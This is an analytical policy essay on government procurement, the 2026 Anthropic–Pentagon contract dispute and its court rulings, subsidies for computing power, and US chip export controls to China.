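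American research contracts often come with an unwritten promise that a company that does the research well may get the production contract without competing for it. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) call this guaranteed demand in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*. The companies in their data received an average of $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million a year in the production contracts that can follow, so a company could benefit from taking a loss on the research.

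In 2021, NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a Moon lander. Blue Origin, a losing bidder, offered to pay up to $2 billion of the costs to stay in the competition. A company would make that offer only if it expected to gain more than a research contract.

Belenzon and Cioaca matched trillions of dollars of federal contracts from 1980 to 2015 to 4,520 publicly traded companies. A company may get more contracts because its research is already going well, so they looked for changes in contracts that had other causes, such as unexpected money from Congress and the end of the Cold War. In the 2023 version of the study, an extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research. Its scientists also published 3% more papers, and it employed 10% more renowned scientists, but there was no effect on patents.

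The evidence that an unwritten promise to buy explains the effect is indirect, because research contracts don't mention such a promise. But the effect was strongest for research that is hard to turn into private sales, where a guaranteed buyer should matter most. It also weakened as the government increasingly separated research from production and opened more orders to competition.

European pre-commercial procurement also deliberately separates the research contract from the later purchase, to be fair to companies that weren't in the programme. The American evidence suggests that this gives companies less reason to invest their own money, since they may do the research and then lose the order. Belenzon and Cioaca find that combining the contracts works best for early-stage research by companies that can also make the product. AI labs fit this description well because they can offer a model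 to customers as soon as they have trained it.

For frontier AI, though, guaranteed demand could make a race worse. If the government promised all its orders to the first lab to reach a certain capability, it would increase the winner's prize, which makes labs hurry in most of the models discussed earlier. Dividing the orders between two labs that met a safety standard would give each less to gain from being a month ahead.

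### Why defence contracts hardly affect the frontier labs

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million with OpenAI, that would be about 1% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was over $20 billion, and about 0.3% of its annualised revenue in autumn 2026, which was near $70 billion. If OpenAI responded like the companies in Belenzon and Cioaca's study, $200 million in research contracts would lead it to spend another $94 million of its own, or about half a day's revenue at the autumn 2026 rate.

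Naudé and Dimitri's 2021 model explains why a rich lab would barely respond to a reward. In the earlier example, a $25 million reward led a company to invest $6.9 million in a project worth $15 million to it. If the project were worth $15 billion and nothing else changed, the company would invest $66 million without the reward, and the reward would add about $17,000.

Besides money, contracts can give a lab access to classified problems and data, and they may reassure other customers. Young companies in the Air Force programme found it easier to raise venture capital after an award, but OpenAI doesn't need a Pentagon contract to attract investors.

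The government could also buy much more. To provide a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, it would have to spend about $7 billion a year with the company, less than 2% of the $420 billion (in 2012 dollars) that federal agencies spent on all contracts in 2015. Such spending might be worthwhile if it improved public services. But it looks like a poor way to encourage invention, because most of it would pay for products that OpenAI already sells to everyone else. It would also help fund the race, unless the government got something in return that private customers don't ask for.

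### Where public orders could still matter

Government purchasing has the most influence over products that few private customers want. A group whose main business is testing AI models may earn a few million dollars a year, so a $5 million order could double its size. If a government paid for the tests, the group would also have less reason to please the AI labs.

Prizes would suit some of this work. An agency could plant hidden flaws in several models and reward the teams that found the most. Maier's complaint about artificial data applies here, though, since planted flaws may be much easier to find than ones that arise in training. A better contest would include real failures from the labs' own models, on a secure computer, and would offer the winner a contract to test the next model.

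Secure chips justify a larger government order, because AI labs have too little reason to pay for protection against a foreign army, while a government needs that protection for its own classified data centres. If the government ordered enough chips to cover the cost of designing them, labs could later buy the same chips without paying for the design. An innovation partnership would be a reasonable way to do this, because the company designing the chip has to work closely with the people who will depend on it. The government would have to watch the price, since it might have only one possible supplier by the end of the partnership.

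Equipment for verifying an agreement between countries has an even smaller market. No ordinary customer wants a device that proves to a foreign inspector how a data centre is using its chips. Governments could promise to buy 10,000 devices from any company whose design survived a year of attempts to fool it. But if Washington alone wrote the specification and chose the supplier, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the device was also a spying tool. The two governments would do better to agree on the test and each send their own experts to attack the device. They would have to promise the purchase before reaching the agreement it supports, because a company can't develop and test such a device in the weeks after a summit.

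Hospitals, courts and tax offices have problems that a general chatbot doesn't solve, and they are often the only large customers for a solution. The Dutch province of North Brabant sponsored a system that uses live traffic data to advise drivers and prevent sudden jams. The system did nothing to bring AGI closer, but a country can gain from adopting such products without inventing AI first.

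## Public procurement as control over AI companies

The Pentagon buys too little AI to change how much the leading labs invest, but its contract terms can still change how the labs behave. Those terms can also restrict the Pentagon. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes.

### How a buyer can govern

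Governments can use purchasing contracts to impose some of the requirements a law would, without a vote in the legislature. If a tax office buys only from labs that let outsiders test their models, a lab that wants the sale has to allow the tests. The office can also require that a person make the final decision to withdraw a benefit, and that the supplier keep records for auditors. The main weakness of procurement as a form of control is that a company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government.

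Security requirements can involve the government more deeply in a company's affairs. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. The harshest measure is exclusion, especially if the government also bars its contractors from using the company's products, because the ban then affects the contractors' own purchases too.

A federal contract can also set an example for other buyers. A city or hospital without its own AI lawyers may copy the terms, but only if it can read them. The Intercept had to sue for the records that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

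A race pulls these conditions in two directions. Officials who fear falling behind want to adopt AI sooner, with fewer tests and limits. They also want more control over suppliers, since a company that can refuse or withdraw its product could slow them down. The two aims fit together because once a government has removed its own limits on how it uses AI, the supplier's limits are the main ones left.

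### American rules from April 2025 to March 2026

The White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025. The one on using AI sets extra rules for "high-impact" systems, which strongly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

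The memorandum on purchasing is meant to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one supplier. It tells them to seek contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere, and to ask for clear prices. Suppliers may not train commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum also says agencies should favour American AI. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so these protections do not apply in roughly the area where the dispute with Anthropic began.

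In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model should be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which the order defines as not favouring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model. The budget office's guidance, issued that December, relies mainly on suppliers' documents and a way for users to report problems. Neutrality is hard to measure. If a separate government version is expensive to maintain, a lab may change the model it sells to everyone.

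Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 treats military AI as an arms race that the fastest side will win. He accepted more risk from imperfectly aligned AI in order to move faster. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and suppliers' ability to meet that schedule was to be a main criterion for choosing them. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The deployment schedule and the contract language both increase the Pentagon's control over its suppliers.

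In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, proposed similar terms for civilian contracts. The government would receive an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose, so the supplier couldn't withdraw the licence if the government breached its usage policy. The AI also couldn't refuse tasks on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. That might be reasonable for a public health agency studying dangerous viruses, but the supplier would have to build a version of its AI that refuses fewer requests and keep that version from leaking.

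### The contract that Anthropic wouldn't sign

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

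Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these written limits, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. Amodei also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

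On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for tasks such as payroll. Agencies began to comply the same day, and GSA suspended Claude on a platform it provides to other agencies.

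Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and banned contractors from using them in defence work.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under each law go to a different court. On 26 March, Judge Lin in California suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's finances.

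The final rulings turned largely on how the two laws define a supply-chain risk:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
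| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model once it was deployed. The government's conduct also looked inconsistent. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws.

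Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit held that training a model not to do certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

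Katsas's reading could affect every AI lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A lab that teaches its model not to help with poisons has also "manipulated" it under that reading. The Pentagon would still have to find a significant risk and show that milder measures weren't reasonably available. But the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law usually associated with hostile suppliers may now apply to an American company whose restrictions hinder the government.

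On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

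The petition was still pending on 20 November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the D.C. ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

### Who should decide what a model may do

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not Amodei. A commander also needs to know that a system will work during an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would work poorly during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

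Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon didn't want either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, according to WFMD. Even if that was true, the two sides could disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to settle the question. The disagreement may also have been wider than the court record suggests. On 20 November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

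Anthropic can reply that a company doesn't command the army by declining to sell it something. A brake manufacturer that has tested its brakes only on cars can refuse to supply them for an aircraft, because it knows more than the customer does about how they fail. "Any lawful use" also offers little protection when the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress hasn't considered what a new technology makes possible.

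These positions conflict less than the speeches suggest. Each side can decide what it is willing to do, and if they can't agree, the Pentagon can buy from another company. Lin accepted this, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

It is harder to decide what the government may do after a supplier refuses. Fear that a future Claude might refuse a military task is a good reason to keep it out of weapons systems, but not to stop the boot manufacturer from using it for payroll. If rival models are equally opaque, replacing Claude with one of them reduces the risk of a refusal but not the risk of an unexpected failure.

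### How much the government and its suppliers depend on each other

AI companies have made it very cheap for agencies to start using their products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. The companies may hope that agencies will find it hard to leave once the price goes up. If moving to a rival would cost an agency $3 million in retraining and new software, its current supplier can charge almost $3 million more than the rival and still be the cheaper choice.

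Some agencies switched easily in 2026. For example, one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Moving the Pentagon's classified work took much longer. The 180-day period ended around the start of September, but on 11 September officials were still preparing to complete the move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to Freedom Bunker, the military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

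The Pentagon's security rules probably made switching harder. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put models on classified networks, and a clearance that takes 18 months protects suppliers that already have it from new competitors. The purchasing memorandum's advice on moving data and models doesn't apply to those networks. The Pentagon could depend less on any one supplier by keeping at least two cleared and regularly running the same tasks on each one's models, though it would have to pay for the duplication.

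Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, proposes that governments use open-weight models, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government holds itself. The government could also retrain the model to remove refusals. But open models still trailed the frontier in Artificial Analysis's October ranking, which doesn't fit Grogan's claim that they have caught up. He also notes that many of the best open models are Chinese, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to prefer those.

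Holding the weights would also solve only part of the problem, because the government would still need the lab for new models. Anthropic already couldn't switch off the models it had delivered, but it could improve them only by replacing them with newly trained ones, so the Pentagon depended on Anthropic mainly for the next model. An irrevocable licence has the same limitation. A government that insists on having the newest model within 30 days needs the lab's continued cooperation even more.

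Anthropic may have depended on the government less than Hegseth expected. It feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked how the measures would affect them. Yet on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin's injunction had suspended the widest bans since March, so the listing doesn't show that a lab can ignore the government. A small company that depended on defence work might not have survived until the injunction.

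### Whether safety terms survive competition

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was criticising a rival that had just taken over a customer, so his opinion isn't good evidence of how well the safeguards work.

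A supplier can keep a condition only while the buyer would lose more by leaving than by accepting it. Suppose the Pentagon would lose 10 units of value by accepting Anthropic's two limits and 30 by changing supplier, so it accepts the limits. If a second supplier were already cleared for the same work, the Pentagon might lose only 5 by changing, and it would leave. Keeping several suppliers ready therefore protects the buyer against lock-in, but it also makes it harder for any one supplier to maintain its safety terms. This reasoning explains why Anthropic would drop most of its restrictions before the talks failed, but not why it then refused to drop the last two despite serious consequences.

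Competition between labs makes it easier for the government to impose safety conditions on them, even though it makes it harder for labs to impose their own. If an agency requires outside testing and one lab refuses, another will probably agree in order to get the contract. Whether the contracts are safe then depends mostly on what officials want, and a race gives them a reason to want speed.

Labs could protect their limits if they all insisted on the same ones. Some staff at OpenAI and Google might welcome this, since employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a formal agreement between competitors about what they will sell could break competition law, and each lab would still gain by leaving the agreement.

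Punishing a supplier may also deter others from selling to the military. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules and preferred terms they could negotiate. His research came before the dispute, but a clause that no supplier may change, enforced by a threat of blacklisting, is nearly the opposite of what they wanted. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

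A limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons would last longer if Congress wrote it into law. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would then exclude the forbidden uses, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limit by changing suppliers. A law would also address the government's objection that an unelected company executive was making the decision. Someone would still have to enforce the law, since a lab that can't see how the military uses its model can't report violations.

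## Subsidies for computing power and limits on its export

A purchasing contract binds only companies that want to sell to the government, but every frontier lab needs chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count the chips in them and stop shipments of new ones, but they can't stop researchers from taking ideas to a new job. The best chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

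### What governments are paying for

| Programme | Public money | What it is mainly meant to secure |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants (United States, 2022) | $39 billion, plus tax credits | A fallback if chips from Taiwan stop coming |
| Faster permits and federal land (United States, 2025) | Little direct spending | A lead in AI |
| Third national chip fund (China, 2024) | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Independence from foreign chips |
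| National AI fund (China, 2025) | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Independence from foreign AI |
| AI gigafactories (European Union, 2026) | Up to €10 billion | Less dependence on foreign data centres |
| IndiaAI Mission (India, 2024) | 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) | An alternative to foreign models |

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips, so the CHIPS Act pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. Data centres need less financial help because the big technology companies building them have plenty of money, but those companies can wait years for permits and electricity. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up their reviews of large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

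In August 2025 the government also became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. According to finanzen.at's *Got $1,000?* (2026), it converted $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme, into 9.9% of the company. The stake comes with no board seat. About a third of the shares stay in escrow until Intel makes progress on the Pentagon's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*.

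The European Commission wants up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies can train and run AI. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026) reports that governments will jointly buy computing time from the winning consortia and expect at least €20 billion of private investment. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

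Much of this money depends on a second phase. In the first, four sites can each get up to €100 million from the EU and three can each get up to €200 million, for a total of up to €1 billion. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips will still be American. Even the full €30 billion is only about two weeks of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

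India's programme rents out chips at subsidised rates and gives free computing time to companies that build Indian models. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete for public support to build a national model. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by the internet company Naver, partly because the team's model reused a component from one of Alibaba's.

But the remaining Korean teams train their models on Nvidia chips. A country that builds its own models on foreign chips can keep its hospitals' AI running if an American lab raises its prices or withdraws its product, but it still needs American permission to buy the next generation of chips. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the European Commission hopes steady demand from the gigafactories will eventually lead to European processors. For now, the Commission has letters of intent from three American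 suppliers.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

A lab can use cheaper compute to test its AI more thoroughly or to make it more powerful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all labs. Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

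- Performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β
- Safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder an AI is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is expressed as odds, so a safety of 4 means the lab has a 4 in 5 chance of not causing a disaster.

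Suppose two identical labs each have a safety of 4, and α and β are both 0.5. A subsidy lets both labs buy four times as much compute, and they divide it as before. This doubles their performance. It would also double their safety if powerful AI were no harder to make safe, but a higher θ takes away some or all of that gain:

| θ | Safety after the subsidy | Chance that one lab avoids disaster | Chance that both do |
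|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 89% | 79% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 44% |

Without the subsidy, the chance that both labs avoid disaster is 64%. The same subsidy therefore helps if θ is 0, makes no difference if it is 1, and does harm if it is 2. In the full model, labs can change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold. When the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes disaster less likely if θ is below α / β and more likely if θ is above it.

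Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger. That finding is mildly encouraging, but it concerns chatbots that mostly needed to avoid giving bad answers. An agent that can break into another company's computers needs much more supervision, which suggests that θ could rise as AI becomes more capable. If it does, a subsidy that was harmless in 2023 might become dangerous.

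### Which lab to subsidise

A discount on computing power for one lab also changes its rivals' behaviour, and if the discount is large enough, they can barely compete. The favoured lab then has little need to worry about speed and can spend its cheap compute on safety, so the chance of disaster falls towards zero. In many of the simulations, however, a small discount makes safety worse, and safety improves only as the discount grows larger.

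Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion this year, so no ordinary subsidy could put one lab so far ahead. The result also assumes that labs care about performance only because it helps them win. A lab that earned more from customers with every improvement would have a reason to keep improving even without rivals.

When only a moderate subsidy is possible, the best recipient depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues examine two labs, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and halve the price of compute for one lab or the other. If θ is high, it is better to help the more productive lab, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners on safety. If θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. If θ is low and either lab could cause a disaster, it can be better to help the less productive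 lab, which might otherwise take risks to catch up.

In the model, a government should help the more careful lab if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and the other lab thinks safety is very easy. When the labs' beliefs about how easy safety is are closer, helping the more careful lab can make disaster more likely than helping its rival would.

Putting the careless lab ahead can also be safer when the labs differ in how much they fear a disaster, because a careless lab that falls behind cuts its safety spending more sharply than a careful one would. By this reasoning, giving cheap public compute to the lab with the best reputation for safety could lead its rivals to test less.

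Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns in simulations across many settings but didn't prove them, and the patterns depend on numbers that no official can measure. The researchers suggest studying a simpler arrangement in which a lab promises a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. A government would still have to check that the lab kept its promise, because cheap chips for safety work, like grants for it, could let the lab use more of its own resources to move faster.

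### How chip limits could lengthen a lead

Export controls make compute scarcer for a rival rather than cheaper at home. With fewer chips, the rival takes longer to train a model, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. The leading country gains time, unless the rival responds by learning to make enough chips itself.

Suppose a country imports a million AI chips a year and makes 200,000. If imports continue, its own production grows by 25% a year. If they stop, every buyer needs local chips, and production doubles each year. The table shows how many chips it adds, in millions:

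| Year | New chips with imports | New chips without imports | Total with imports | Total without imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 12.6 |

The ban leaves the country with just over a third of the chips it would otherwise have had if AGI arrives at the end of year three, but with 50% more than it would otherwise have had if AGI arrives at the end of year six. People who expect AGI soon therefore have a much better reason to support a ban than people who expect it in the 2040s.

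The result depends heavily on how fast production can grow. If production without imports grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the country would have only half as many chips after six years as it would have had with imports. This is why the United States has also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment since October 2022. If the rival would have pushed for self-sufficiency anyway, the controls do less harm to the leader.

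A longer national lead doesn't automatically give American labs more time to be careful, because each lab's closest rivals are other American labs, which an export ban doesn't slow down. For the labs to use the lead to take more care, the United States would also need a common rule for them.

Export controls could also backfire if a Chinese lab that falls behind because it has too few chips uses less of its compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues don't examine export controls, but their explanation for why a subsidy can backfire suggests this danger.

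### The rules on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the American limits. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). That summer the administration let sales resume and asked for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

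In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that some officials had come to think controlled sales of older chips could slow China's drive for independence while the newest chips stayed out of its reach.

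Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the formal US rule of January 2026 on exporting H200 chips to China. Officials stopped refusing applications by default and began to judge each one separately. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many chips to China as it sold for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

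The tariff made the chips harder to sell. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing was reportedly worried that someone could tamper with them during their stop in the United States. By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none.

Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the American official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that shipments of the chips to China were still "trivial". The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Even then, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

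By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales for the quarter to 25 October, but that figure covers every licensed product in the H200's generation.

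Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these products to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (interview in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). If that became policy, the United States would be trying to keep China a fixed distance behind instead of cutting off its supply.

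### Whether the controls are working

Supporters of the export limits can point to the prices and orders of Nvidia chips in China. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. This demand suggests that Chinese chips are not as good as even the weaker card. CNA says that domestic chips still can't match some of the H200's abilities, especially for training.

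Critics of export controls can point to China's market for AI servers, where the research firm TrendForce expects the foreign share to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, leaving nearly 80% to Chinese suppliers. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying Beijing has become more confident about making its own chips. Xi regularly raised export controls with Biden, but they barely came up at his September summit with Trump.

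Neither set of figures isolates the effect of American policy, because nobody can observe how China would have fared without controls. Both governments restrict the H200, so Chinese buyers would face some shortage even if Washington lifted its limits. A market share of 80% is also weak evidence of how much compute China has, because a company can dominate a market that is short of supply.

The failed reopening of H200 sales suggests that by 2026, relaxing the controls was unlikely to reverse China's push for self-sufficiency, whether or not the controls had started it. American officials hoped the sales would keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips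 to China* (2026).

Export controls can also lead to retaliation. China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need. It has since suspended the ban, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November.

### Renting chips in another country

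A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was already a leading customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought Chinese companies were responsible for much of that growth.

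On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and shipments to Malaysia and four other countries generally need one too. The rule also formally withdrew Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

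Suppliers must find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Chinese company could still try to rent through a chain of companies in different countries, so the rule's effectiveness will depend on how well suppliers check their customers.

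The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had long said its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation.

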